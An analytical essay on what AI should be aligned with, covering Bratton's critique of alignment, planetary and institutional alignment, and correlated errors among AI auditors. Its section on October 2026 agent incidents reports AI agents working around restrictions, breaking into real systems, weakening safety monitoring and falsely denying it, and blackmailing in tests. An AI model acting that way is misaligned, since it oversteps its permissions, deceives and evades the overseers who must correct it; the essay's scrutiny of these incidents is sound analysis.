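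Weak agreements sometimes lead to strong ones. The Vienna Convention of 1985, on the ozone layer, committed governments to little more than research and sharing information. Two years later, the Montreal Protocol set a timetable for cutting CFCs and other ozone-depleting chemicals. The United States, then one of the largest producers of CFCs, had signed the Vienna Convention on the day it opened for signature.

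## What AI should be aligned with, if not only human values

The companies that signed the Paris Call promised outside testing of their AI systems, but testers need some idea of how a system should behave. Most AI researchers would say that a system should do what people intend, or act on what people value. Bratton questioned that answer in "After Alignment", a lecture in London on 28 June 2023. The Berggruen Institute (2023) describes the lecture as the capstone to Antikythera's first round of design research.

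He thinks people judge AI by how closely it resembles them, whether they fear the resemblance or want more of it. If developers fit a system tightly to present norms, people can't learn much from it that they don't already believe. He expects AI to matter most for what it reveals, so he concludes that present norms help make AI work but are a poor long-term standard for it. He also concludes that societies will have to adapt to AI.

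### "AI is just us" and "AI is not us"

Bratton starts from two popular views. In the first, which he associates with AI ethics, AI is "just us", a mirror of the societies that built it and of their prejudices. In the second, which he associates with alignment, AI has moved so far from human values that people must align it with them before it does serious harm. He asks how AI can automatically reflect human values and also dangerously fail to reflect them. In his MIT lecture for Antikythera, he called holding both views "doublethink" and said that the same person sometimes expresses both in one sentence. He calls the view that AI is, or ought to be, a reflection of human beings and their society "reflectionism".

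Imran, Lulla and Sappington (2025), in *The Subject of Emergent Misalignment in Superintelligence*, write that AI mirrors institutions such as competitive markets, and they also call for "re-centering the human subject". These two views needn't conflict, because they usually concern different features of a system, and a single system could easily both copy human faults and miss human aims. In 2018 Reuters reported that Amazon had abandoned a hiring program that marked down CVs containing the word "women's". The program had learned from the company's past hiring, so it reflected people too closely. The philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, describes an agent that learned to play a boat-racing game by maximising its score. It went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. No human player would have thought that collecting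 points this way was the aim.

Bratton partly accepts this, saying that both views can hold once people specify what they mean by alignment. He still objects that both use human society as the standard and so miss previously unknown similarities between brains and machines. His example is research on how AI detects edges in images, which he says led scientists to an unidentified mechanism in human brains. He is probably referring to units that respond where a finely patterned area meets a smooth one. Researchers described these in an image-recognition network in 2021, and two years later another team reported similar cells in the visual cortex of mice. This is a good example of learning about brains from AI, although the evidence came from mice rather than humans.

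### Alignment overfitting

Overfitting happens when a model follows its training data so closely that it does worse on new cases. For example, a curve that passes exactly through ten noisy measurements can badly miss the eleventh. Bratton says that "alignment overfitting is real" without defining it, but his example makes the meaning fairly clear. He says ethical concern and companies' worries about their brands had produced "prudish" chatbots that couldn't discuss sex or violence in any meaningful way. He grants that AI could do terrible things with the worst human preoccupations, but he finds it strange to develop a new kind of intelligence that can't discuss two things that did so much to shape animal intelligence.

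The usual training method can narrow a model's answers in just this way. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to give each answer a score, r, that predicts their choices. A common formula for the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If 60 per cent of raters prefer A, the gap between the scores is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The developers then train the chatbot to get high scores, with a penalty of strength β for straying from its original behaviour. At its optimum, this training multiplies the original odds of A over B by e^(gap/β). If the chatbot originally gave the two answers equally often, then with β at 1 it will now give A 60 per cent of the time, matching the raters. With β at 0.1, a fairly ordinary setting, the odds become about 58 to 1, so the chatbot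 gives B less than 2 per cent of the time, although 40 per cent of raters preferred it.

This supports Bratton's complaint about narrowness. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) similarly criticises current methods for treating people's preferences as if they were all alike and never changed. But the word "overfitting" also implies that the system fails by some better measure, as the eleventh measurement reveals that a curve was fitted too closely to the first ten. Bratton's measure is whether AI contributes to "viable planetary futures". This is a third candidate for what AI should be aligned with, alongside what users want and what people would value on reflection.

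### A useful tactic and a poor foundation

Bratton supports alignment in the everyday sense, which he calls lower-case alignment. He credits its researchers with RLHF and with work on how models improve as they grow. He considers upper-case Alignment, the use of human values as a long-run standard, "an inadequate grounding".

At MIT he showed a chart comparing degree of alignment with quality of outcome. He wanted to explore the corner with "less alignment and net positive outcomes", although people usually assume that more alignment is better and less is riskier. Antikythera's *Synthetic Intelligence* calls this combination "productive disalignment" and describes simple alignment with existing values as "inadequate and even dangerous".

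In 1846 more than a tenth of the women who gave birth in one Vienna clinic died, mostly of childbed fever. The next year Ignaz Semmelweis made the doctors wash their hands in a chlorine solution, and by 1848 the death rate was below 2 per cent. Many leading doctors still rejected his explanation. An AI that agreed with them would have told hospitals that handwashing was unnecessary, while one that disagreed would have saved lives. The second AI would have contradicted only the doctors' beliefs, not their goal of keeping patients alive, and by that standard it would have been the better aligned of the two.

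In a harder case, the AI departs from people's values as well as their beliefs. An AI that shared the values of Athenian citizens in 400 BCE would have defended slavery, and we'd now think a less aligned one better. But we think so because of our own values. The corner of the chart that interests Bratton does have cases in it, but someone has to judge a case's outcome before placing it there.

### Alignment in both directions

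The lecture concludes that alignment must run both ways, with AI "aligning to culture's wisdom, culture to AI's disclosures". Bratton is particularly interested in what three Antikythera researchers call an epistemic overhang, which arises when AI discovers things that human science has trouble absorbing. He thinks such discoveries are the point of AI, not a fault in it.

He restated the idea for Antikythera's *The Singularity will not be Singular + The Stack Decade* (2026), the announcement of two lectures in San Francisco. He says AI's abilities grow exponentially while social change stays linear, so the gap between them widens every day. He opposes locking models down or making them mirror consensus values, and wants open, decentralised AI with norms that people work out "one context at a time". But if societies change that slowly, they'll have trouble doing their part in the exchange.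 Slowing AI down would also narrow the gap.

Researchers in human-computer interaction use "bidirectional alignment" differently. In *Position: Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2024), which draws on a review of more than 400 papers, the term covers both aligning AI with humans and aligning humans with AI. The second means helping people adjust their thinking and behaviour as the technology advances. Human values remain the main goal. In *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*, Weyl, Evans and White (2026) use "reverse alignment" for a third idea, that societies should redesign their institutions, skills and norms so that they can use AI safely and share its benefits.

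Suppose a hospital buys an AI system that reads X-rays. Alignment in the human-computer interaction sense would mean that the radiologists learn when to trust the system and when to overrule it. Under reverse alignment, the hospital would change who signs the report and who compensates the patient after a mistake. Bratton's version would apply if the system found that two diseases in the textbooks were really one, and the doctors had to change their idea of the illness. The first two changes help people pursue aims they already have, but Bratton expects the third kind to change some of those aims too.

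Weyl and colleagues also show why it matters whether people adapt to a system or correct it. India's Aadhaar numbers helped bring banking and direct payments to hundreds of millions of people, but failed identity checks have denied others food rations and pensions. Those people had to adapt to a system that somebody should have corrected.

### What users want

Gabriel lists six things an AI could align with: a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests or values. The first three roughly amount to what users want. An AI that follows instructions literally may miss their purpose, as in the boat race, so most researchers prefer intentions. Companies also rely heavily on revealed preferences, the ones people show through their choices, because clicks and ratings are easy to collect.

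*Toward a Theory of Value* calls this practice the "preferentist" approach, a term from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues. The approach assumes that preferences represent values well enough, that being rational means satisfying as many preferences as possible, and that aligning AI with preference data will make it safe.

Gabriel gives three reasons to doubt that AI should be aligned with people's preferences. People want things that harm them, as addicts do. They also have preferences about how others should live, including malicious ones. And people who have had little tend to expect little, so an AI that gives them only what they ask for may help keep them deprived. Inferring preferences from behaviour is also technically difficult, because the same behaviour fits many aims. Someone who buys the cheapest bread every day may be poor, thrifty or fond of that bread.

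*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an emerging consensus that aligning AI with revealed preferences isn't enough. What people react to can differ from what they want. An audit of Twitter by Smitha Milli and colleagues found that its ranking system, which aimed for engagement, promoted emotional posts and posts hostile to the other political side, but users didn't prefer the political posts it chose for them.

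### What people would value on reflection

A better target might be what people would want after thinking it over. In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed an ambitious version called coherent extrapolated volition, in which a superintelligent AI would work out what humanity would want if people were wiser, better informed and less confused, and had more time to deliberate (*Positive Alignment*, 2026). *Positive Alignment* doesn't assume that this deliberation would lead to one coherent answer. Gabriel notes that a well-informed person can still want to hurt others.

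*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) takes a more modest approach, defining values as criteria that people use when making choices and that aren't merely means to something else. A patient might choose a doctor for her candour, for example, and researchers can ask people about real choices like this.

Gabriel thinks the task is to find principles that people with very different beliefs could each accept as fair, not to find the true moral theory and build it into machines. He considers three ways to find these principles. The first looks for views that most cultures already share, such as basic human rights. The second asks what people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society. The third combines people's views by voting or a similar procedure. In *A matter of principle?* (2025), he and Geoff Keeling apply this to chatbots. They criticise the common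 rule that AI should be helpful, honest and harmless as incomplete and as having the wrong kind of justification. According to the summary of a talk at the University of Oxford, the rule lacks a justification that the people affected could accept.

Other recent work also rejects the idea that AI should simply mirror human values. *Justice After Identity* (2026) treats people's preferences as evidence about how AI should behave, but not as decisive, since a discriminatory policy can be popular. It suggests borrowing John Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their principles and their judgements about particular cases until the two fit. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) proposes that every AI system should be competent within the limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and should adapt to local values only above that fixed minimum.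 However, requiring lawfulness brings back some of the disagreement about values, because laws differ and some are unjust.

Reflection is a less reliable test when the AI has influenced the person reflecting. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) measures endorsement with a function D(τ; θ_T), where τ is the full history of a person's interactions with an AI and θ_T is what that person prefers at the end, time T. A high value means that the person would rather things had gone differently. Suppose someone asks an assistant for help learning the piano, and it gets them hooked on short videos until they no longer care about music. At time T they regret nothing, so D is low and the assistant scores well. The paper also mentions asking for endorsement at several times, which would catch this case if the person were asked early enough.

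Bratton admits that he is describing alignment in its "popular and populist guise" more than in serious research. This weakens his argument considerably, because Yudkowsky had rejected people's current wishes as a target nineteen years before the lecture, and Gabriel had done so three years before it. His argument remains a fair criticism of industry practice, which still relies heavily on ratings. His more philosophical objection also stands, because even the best of these proposals leave the final decision to human judgement, and Bratton wants a standard outside it.

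### The viability of the living Earth

Christina Lu, Dalena Tran and Connor Cook tried to imagine such a standard at work in Whole Earth Codec, a project they developed in Antikythera's 2023 studio. Bratton presented it in the second half of "After Alignment". He says the project is less about how an AI may align with "you or me" than about how it would align with the wider ecosystem.

Companies train large models mostly on whatever data people have left in public view. The designers propose instead to collect ecological data first and treat data about individuals as a small part of it. Their codec, a device or program that converts signals into a code and back, would turn sounds, chemical readings, images and other signals into one common format so that a single model could relate them to one another. The name for this arrangement, "folding the gaze", refers to an observatory that points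 inward at the planet it stands on.

Much of the best data is private, so Bratton suggests federated learning. A hundred farms could each train a copy of a soil model on their own records and send back only the changes to the model's numbers, which a central computer would average. He says people could then benefit from the data and still "keep it private". That is a little optimistic, since researchers showed in 2019 that an attacker can sometimes reconstruct the original data from such changes. Ecological data can also be personal, because a microphone that records birds in a forest also records the people who walk there.

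The bigger gap is that the Codec has no stated goal. A model that predicts a forest perfectly could serve a conservation agency or a logging company equally well. The Codec gives an AI much more knowledge of the Earth, but aligning the AI with the Earth would also require deciding what it should do with that knowledge.

María Pérez-Ortiz, a computer scientist at University College London, comes closer to a working method in *Position: AI Must Become Planet-Centered, Not Just Human-Centered* (2026). She presents planet-centred AI as an extension of human-centred AI. She begins with "wicked" problems, a term from 1970s planning theory for problems whose goals people dispute and whose conditions change when anyone intervenes. Standard machine learning assumes a fixed goal and a future that resembles the past. Those assumptions work very well for arranging the turbines in a wind farm, but they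 fail for conservation or climate policy.

Her principles cover four stages of a project. The table applies them to one of her examples, AI that detects poachers and plans rangers' patrols.

| Stage | Principle | Applied to patrols |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the problem | Map the wider system, and say how the AI's output should change it | Include villages, donors and armed groups as well as animals |
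| Designing the model | Prepare for several possible futures, including sudden change | Ask what happens if poachers move elsewhere or arm themselves |
| Evaluating it | Show trade-offs, and compare with using no AI | Count violence and local trust as well as arrests, and compare with paying local wardens |
| Using it | Watch its effects on the whole system, and decide beforehand when to stop | Withdraw it if attacks on rangers increase |

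In the design stage, she favours methods that limit the worst mistake over methods that do best on average. Suppose foresters can plant pine, worth 10 if the climate stays mild and nothing if it turns dry, or a mixed wood, worth 7 if mild and 6 if dry. If the chance of a mild climate is 80 per cent, pine is worth 8 on average and the mixed wood 6.8, so foresters maximising average value would plant pine. But in a dry climate, pine would leave them 6 worse off than the mixed wood, while in a mild one the mixed wood would leave them only 3 worse off than pine. Foresters who want to minimise their largest possible regret would therefore plant the mixed wood. This choice makes more sense the less they trust the 80 per cent estimate.

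She also warns of the rebound effect, citing a study in which self-driving technology cut a car's operating emissions by an average of 21 per cent. If that saving applies to every mile, people could drive about 27 per cent further (1/0.79 − 1) before the extra driving cancelled it out. Estimates of the extra driving range from 2 to 47 per cent, so the cars could reduce emissions or raise them. When manufacturing and infrastructure are included, the study found that electric self-driving cars may emit about 8 per cent more than ordinary electric ones.

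Pérez-Ortiz makes the testable claim that, on wicked problems, AI optimised for narrow goals is more likely to worsen instability in the wider system than to reduce it. She says that planet-centred systems should do measurably better, and that the idea fails if they don't. It is good that she commits herself to a test, but it will be difficult to run because, as she also says, wicked problems have no definitive measure of success. A critic and a defender could look at the same patrols and disagree about whether they had worked.

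### From what AI reveals to what people ought to do

Bratton says that AI will disclose things "to which culture must and will align". "Will" is a prediction and "must" is a demand, and evidence for one isn't evidence for the other. As with climate science, facts alone can't settle what people ought to do. Gabriel makes this point about AI, and he includes facts about what people already believe. The Vienna death rates gave doctors a reason to wash their hands only because the doctors wanted their patients to survive.

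Discoveries can still change moral rules by giving people new facts to apply their values to. In 2021 a team led by Jonathan Birch reviewed some 300 scientific studies for the British government and found strong evidence that octopuses and crabs can feel pain. The next year Parliament included these animals in a law on animal sentience. The evidence worked together with a value people already held, extending their concern about suffering to animals that most of them had ignored. An AI could probably make many discoveries of this kind, and they may be the best cases for bidirectional alignment.

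### Whether "viable" is a human value

The same difficulty applies to the third target. About 50 million years ago the Earth had no polar ice sheets, and relatives of alligators lived in the Arctic. The planet was viable, but most of today's coastal cities would have been under water. "Viable" has to mean viable for something, and people who choose a planet with today's forests and harvests over that one are making a value judgment. Pérez-Ortiz more or less accepts this when she describes ecosystems and other species "as conditions for human flourishing".

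Gabriel's sixth target already allowed for the Earth. He writes that an AI that follows people's moral principles could take account of animal welfare, unborn people and the intrinsic value of nature. So the third target does seem to return to the second, at least in where its authority comes from, because a human being has to do the valuing.

A human value doesn't have to be about human beings. Someone who wants whales to survive after the last person has died holds a human value about whales. A list of what users want would rarely include this, and a vote among living people might not either. An explicit planetary target makes developers look for harms that are slow, far away or suffered by creatures that can't complain. Pérez-Ortiz cites surveys finding that only 16 to 26 per cent of AI ethics guidelines deal explicitly with non-human life or the environment.

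Viability also limits the other two targets, because people can't get much of what they value without food and a tolerable climate. It would be alarming as the only target, since the quickest way for an AI to keep the biosphere stable might be to reduce the human population drastically. Bratton doesn't propose this, and his hopes for planetary sapience depend on human civilisation lasting. But he needs something like human rights to rule it out, and these come from the second target.

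### Who decides which disclosures count

In 2017 Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski of Stanford University reported that a neural network, given photographs of a gay man and a straight man, could tell which was gay 81 per cent of the time. They suggested that it might be detecting the effects of hormones on the face, which would have been an uncomfortable discovery to which a culture might have to adapt. Agüera y Arcas, Margaret Mitchell and Alexander Todorov then surveyed 8,000 Americans and found that differences in glasses, make-up, facial hair and the angle of selfies could explain much of the result. The network had apparently learned how people present themselves on dating sites, which is largely a matter of culture rather than biology.

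A society that had rushed to align itself with the first report would have done a lot of harm. *Synthetic Intelligence* recognises the general danger and lists AI findings so counterintuitive that people can hardly confirm them among its problems, but the lecture includes no procedure for telling a true disclosure from a false one. At a minimum, independent researchers should be able to check a finding before anyone has to live by it.

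Even a true finding does not determine who may decide how to respond to it. Baum and Steingrüber (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, compare leaving such decisions to the people affected with leaving them to experts in ethics. Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, examine crowdsourcing, RLHF and giving a model a written constitution. They conclude that none of these gives an AI the political legitimacy to take sides where reasonable people disagree. If they are right, a company could hardly settle such disagreements by announcing what its model has discovered.

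Bratton said in 2023 that "who is in charge" was the right question about AI. In 2026 he answered that norms should emerge from many separate settings. This works well enough where the settings don't affect one another, as when a hospital and a school adopt different rules for chatbots. It doesn't work for carbon dioxide, because countries share an atmosphere and can't each choose their own level.

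Schwerzmann and Campolo (2025) argue in *Desired behaviors* that alignment treats ethics as a problem of control, and so weakens people's ability to make political decisions about living with AI. Bratton could take this as support for his view, but telling a society that it must adapt to what AI reveals could weaken that ability in the same way.

### The agent incidents of October 2026

In 2023, when most people knew AI as a chatbot, Bratton said that AI's departure from human culture was already a reality and not "a disaster". On 9 October 2026 Anthropic reported that during tests and internal use its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. On 20 October OpenAI described two cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken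 the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied it.

Both companies had disclosed more dangerous behaviour in July. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that Anthropic's models had broken into real systems during security tests, after a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet. When Anthropic later edited one transcript to make it clearer that the target was real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still attacked. The company judged the behaviour misaligned but narrow, because the models were still trying to solve the exercises they had been given.

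Bratton can fairly say that these were failures of lower-case alignment, which he has always wanted. He has a better reply in Anthropic's explanation of why Claude had earlier resorted to blackmail in some tests. According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, the company traced this to internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on preserving itself. If so, the model misbehaved because it had absorbed human culture too faithfully, and making AI more like us would not guarantee safety, as Bratton has said all along.

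The reply is good but incomplete. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation for its two cases, so nobody can yet blame them on science fiction. Anthropic says it has removed the blackmail from newer models, and if so, it did so by bringing them closer to norms that people had chosen. Most people who wrote about evil machines meant them as villains. A model that copies these villains is "just us" because it reproduces the culture's stories, but it is also "not us" because it violates the culture's values.

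Bratton's claim is much more convincing for what AI finds than for what it does. People can take time to check a strange result about brains or diseases, and if it is wrong, they have lost only that time. But an agent that gets round a restriction on a government website has already acted by the time people check. The harm depends largely on what the agent can access, and Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In this small case, an institution adapted to what AI had revealed, but it did so by restricting the AI.

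The false denial at OpenAI is harder to deal with because it means people can't rely on asking an agent what it has done. They need records that the agent can't alter and someone else to read them, which is part of the case for institutional alignment.

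## Aligning societies of humans and AI agents through institutions

Institutional alignment is the proposal to govern many AI agents through roles, rules and mutual checks as well as by training each one. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas proposed it in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, a short paper from March 2026. James Evans is a sociologist at the University of Chicago, and all three belong to the same research team at Google.

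They expect the next jump in intelligence to come from how people and machines organise themselves, as they think earlier jumps did. They reject the idea of a "singularity", in which one machine improves itself until it is far more intelligent than anyone else.

Evans and colleagues start their history with primates, whose intelligence, they say, grew with the size of their social groups. Language then let each generation build on what the last one knew, and writing, law and bureaucracy let people coordinate for longer than a lifetime. A Sumerian scribe who kept the grain accounts didn't know how they served the economy as a whole, so Evans and colleagues call the accounting system "functionally more intelligent than he was". The claim about primates is open to doubt, though the rest of the history doesn't depend on it. In 2017 Alex DeCasien and colleagues compared more than 140 primate species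 and found that diet predicted brain size better than group size did.

They argue that AI continues this history because language models learn from what people have written for one another. An agent can also copy itself, hand parts of a job to the copies and combine the results. They expect the most capable systems to be mixed groups of people and agents.

They compare RLHF, the usual training on people's ratings, to a parent correcting a child, and say it can't scale to billions of agents. As stated, this isn't quite right, because a company can train a model once and run a billion copies, all of which behave roughly as the raters wanted. Large numbers become a problem when the harm lies in how agents affect one another. In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues put simple pricing programs in a simulated market, and the programs learned to keep prices high without exchanging any messages. If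 one program cut its price, its rival cut too for a while, and then both raised their prices again. A rater who looked at a single price would have seen nothing wrong.

Evans and colleagues want agents to have institutions. A courtroom works because "judge", "attorney" and "jury" are well-defined roles, and agents could have similar digital roles. They add that an agent's identity matters less than whether it can do what the role requires. But real courts also restrict who can fill each role. A judge can't hear her brother's case, and a lawyer can't represent both sides. A trial would be worthless if copies of one model served as judge, prosecutor and defence lawyer, even though every role was filled.

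### An AI auditor at the labour department

The proposal is most concrete about governments. Evans and colleagues ask "who audits the auditors" when AI systems help decide who gets a job, a benefit or a prison sentence. They propose that different branches of government have their own AI systems to check companies' systems and one another's. For example, a labour department's AI could audit a firm's hiring algorithm for disparate impact, where a rule that looks neutral screens out one group much more than another.

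American regulators have a rough test for discrimination in hiring, the four-fifths rule of 1978. Suppose a firm's hiring algorithm passes 60 of 200 men (30 per cent) and 40 of 200 women (20 per cent). The women's rate is two thirds of the men's, which is below four fifths, so the firm may have to show that its criteria are related to the job. An AI auditor could go further by submitting thousands of invented applications, in pairs that differ only in the applicant's name, and checking which ones the algorithm rejects.

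Existing law shows how much such an auditor depends on the institution around it. Since July 2023 New York City has required employers to publish yearly bias audits of their automated hiring software. Lucas Wright and colleagues looked at 391 employers and found audits from only 18. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their software, so a missing audit doesn't prove that anyone broke it. A public auditor with a right to inspect the software would fix that. But even an accurate auditor can't help if its department is told not to look, and in April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to make disparate-impact cases a low priority.

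Evans and colleagues appeal to the founders of the United States, who wanted power to check power. In 1788, James Madison expected ambition to make this work, because officials would resist one another to protect their own offices. An AI auditor has no career to lose, so the pressure would have to fall on the officials who run it and the company that supplies it.

### A conversation inside one model

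For evidence that intelligence is social, the paper relies on an experiment that Evans and Agüera y Arcas helped run. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) studied two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which are language models that write out long reasoning before they answer. They collected this reasoning on 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and following instructions, and gave the same problems to ordinary chat models from the same families.

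Another AI, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then searched all the models' reasoning for signs of conversation. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was 35 percentage points more likely than its ordinary counterpart's to contain a question and its answer, 21 points more likely to switch perspective and 19 points more likely to reconcile two views. The gaps for QwQ-32B were 46, 38 and 34 points. Longer reasoning didn't explain the differences. When DeepSeek-R1 had to rewrite the sentence "I flung my hatred into the burning fire", Gemini counted seven perspectives, including one that kept suggesting livelier words and one that objected when a suggestion changed the meaning. Kim and colleagues call this a "society of thought".

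To test whether the conversation helped, the researchers used a tool to break the internal activity of a smaller, 8-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek-R1 into 32,768 simpler features. One feature tends to be active on words like "Oh!" in conversations between people. The researchers strengthened it while the model played Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic, such as making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Over 1,024 puzzles, accuracy rose from 27.1 to 54.8 per cent. When they weakened the feature, accuracy fell to 23.8 per cent.

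Finally, they trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, on the same game and rewarded it almost entirely for right answers. Its accuracy rose from near zero to about 58 per cent, and its written reasoning became more conversational, although they had not rewarded that. Models first trained on dialogues also learned faster than models first trained on monologues about the same problems. After 40 further steps of training, the Qwen model that started with dialogues scored about 38 per cent, compared with about 28 per cent for the one that started with monologues. For a Llama model, the scores after 150 steps were 40 per cent with dialogues and 18 per cent with monologues.

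### From one model to a society

The doubling of accuracy is impressive, but it may have less to do with conversation than with checking. The strengthened model compared its result with the target nearly six more times per puzzle, and a model that checks more often will probably do better whether or not it sounds surprised. Weakening the feature made the model's reasoning much less like a conversation but lowered accuracy by only 3.3 points. Strengthening a random conversational feature led to accuracy about 4 points higher than strengthening a random other feature, so most of the effect comes from the one feature the researchers chose.

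The training results are good evidence that arguing with itself helps a small model learn, but weaker evidence that the model works like a well-run group. It learned to raise competing ideas but hardly learned to reconcile them, and the Qwen model that wasn't trained on dialogues eventually caught up with the one that was.

Evans and colleagues say that conversation "causally accounts for" the advantage of leading reasoning models on hard tasks, but the causal tests used much smaller models, mostly on arithmetic puzzles. Kim and colleagues are more careful. They decline to say whether the models' reasoning is a discussion among simulated people or one mind imagining such a discussion.

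That distinction matters a good deal for institutions. Courts, markets and audits exist mainly because people have different interests and hide things. The voices in a model's reasoning share the same weights, information and aim of getting the answer right, so none of them can gain by lying to the others. The experiment also measured accuracy, and a model that reasons better isn't necessarily easier to govern. The results support the claim that disagreement can improve thinking, but the claim about governing agents needs other evidence.

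### Agentworld

Bratton's *Agentworld* is a 60-page research brief on what a society of people and agents might be like, and it invites papers for a special issue of Antikythera's journal. Bratton asks readers to consider 8 billion people living beside 800 billion or a trillion "non-human human-level minds", and what "society" would then mean. He describes the brief as a set of scenarios and concepts for a culture that is still forming, not a prediction.

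The ratio is at least 100 agents to each person. If each agent made one decision a day that deserved a minute of human attention, everyone alive would have at least 100 minutes of checking to do each day. Bratton expects most communication to be between agents, while people set values and oversee the whole system.

His section on agent institutions expands the March paper's argument. He thinks building better agents won't be enough, because large groups also need "scaffolds" of rules, roles and precedents. He grants that markets are good at coordinating strangers through prices, but guilt, sickness and beauty aren't simply things to trade, so societies also have courts and health services, and agents will need something similar. One institution's reliable output should become another's input, as when a court accepts a laboratory's report. He also wants institutions to include deliberate conflict,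 such as teams that attack a system to find its weaknesses, and to allow for different legal traditions. He admits that legitimacy will be a serious problem, because agents may decide too fast and too obscurely for people to review each decision.

Bratton argues that societies should adapt to AI as well as AI to them (an idea discussed further in another section), and that the best way to achieve this is "deep and rapid diffusion", with little coordination beforehand. Hospitals, law firms and schools would adopt agents, discover what they were good for and change in response. Alignment would be "a co-evolutionary outcome of contact" rather than something to settle in advance.

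This makes some sense, since nobody can write good rules for uses that nobody has thought of, and traffic laws came after cars. But it fits badly with his section on institutions, where he says that human institutions change at a different pace from AI models. Fast diffusion would often put agents to work before anyone had built the institutions to check them. That is tolerable where mistakes are small and reversible, but it is a poor way to introduce an agent that can empty bank accounts.

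### Five auditors with one blind spot

Mutual checks work best when the checkers make different mistakes. Suppose a labour department has five AI auditors, each of which misses a violation 20 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five miss the same violation is

0.2⁵ = 0.00032, or about 0.03 per cent.

Now suppose they share a flaw. Perhaps all five learned from similar records in which a certain kind of discrimination looks normal. The flaw makes them fail together on 10 per cent of violations. To keep each auditor's overall rate at 20 per cent, each must miss a fraction q of the remaining violations, where

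0.1 + 0.9q = 0.2, so q = 1/9.

The chance that all five miss a violation is then 0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)⁵, which is 10.0 per cent. Out of 1,000 violations, about 100 would get past all five of these auditors, while probably none would get past five independent ones. Testing the auditors one at a time would show no difference between the two groups.

Testing the auditors in pairs would show that their errors were correlated, but not why. Two independent auditors together miss 4 per cent of violations, while two with the shared flaw miss 11.1 per cent, a correlation of 0.44 between their errors. The same correlation could arise without a shared flaw, because some violations are harder to spot than others. For one smooth spread of difficulty, from obvious to nearly invisible, the chance that n auditors all miss a violation is 1/(4n + 1). This matches the shared-flaw figures for one and two auditors,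 but not for larger groups.

| Source of the errors | One auditor misses | Two both miss | All five miss | All fifty miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent mistakes | 20% | 4% | 0.03% | Practically never |
| A shared flaw | 20% | 11.1% | 10% | 10% |
| Violations of varying difficulty | 20% | 11.1% | 4.8% | 0.5% |

More auditors help when violations merely vary in difficulty, but do almost nothing about a shared flaw.

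Human institutions can also fail because their members share blind spots. In 2006 the main credit rating agencies were giving their top grade to huge numbers of securities backed by American mortgages. Having several agencies didn't help much, because they used similar models and data from years when house prices had mostly risen. Moody's later downgraded 83 per cent of the mortgage securities it had given its top grade in 2006. Still, people who grew up in different places and trained in different professions usually have somewhat different blind spots, whereas a department can quickly fill five posts with the same AI model.

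### How often language models fail together

A correlation of 0.44 is not far-fetched. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven companies to judge, for 1,000 pairs of sentences, whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent votes that would carry the same information, where k is the number of judges and ρ the average correlation:

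k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

The nine judges were therefore equivalent to about two independent judges. The panel scored 72.0 per cent, and its best member scored 71.8. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. At that correlation between errors, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones.

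Kohli's comparable figure for human annotators was 5.8 votes. The comparison favors people, because the correct answer was the one most of 100 annotators gave, so a mistake that most people make wouldn't be counted.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors. This complicates institutional alignment because a department that buys the most accurate AI auditors may also be buying the most similar ones, which would make fewer mistakes but be less likely to catch one another's.

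The same researchers simulated a hiring market with 20 employers and real résumés. Each employer picked a language model at random to rank applicants for the same job, then interviewed the top quarter. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the rankings had been independent, that figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or 0.3 per cent. Some of those applicants were surely wrong for the job, but someone whom the models underrate has no other employer to try, and a labour department's AI auditor may miss the problem if it runs on a similar model. In a separate test, models acting as judges overrated weaker models because they marked an answer as correct when it matched their own mistake.

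Pairwise correlations can also hide the worst cases, as the table of auditors suggests. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proved this in general and tested 67 models from 21 providers on mathematics problems. All 67 were wrong on the same 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2 per cent, while a statistical model based on the pairwise correlations predicted just over 2 per cent. The extra failures look more like a shared flaw than ordinary variation in difficulty. However, 17 cases is a small number, and mistakes in the answer key would produce the same pattern.

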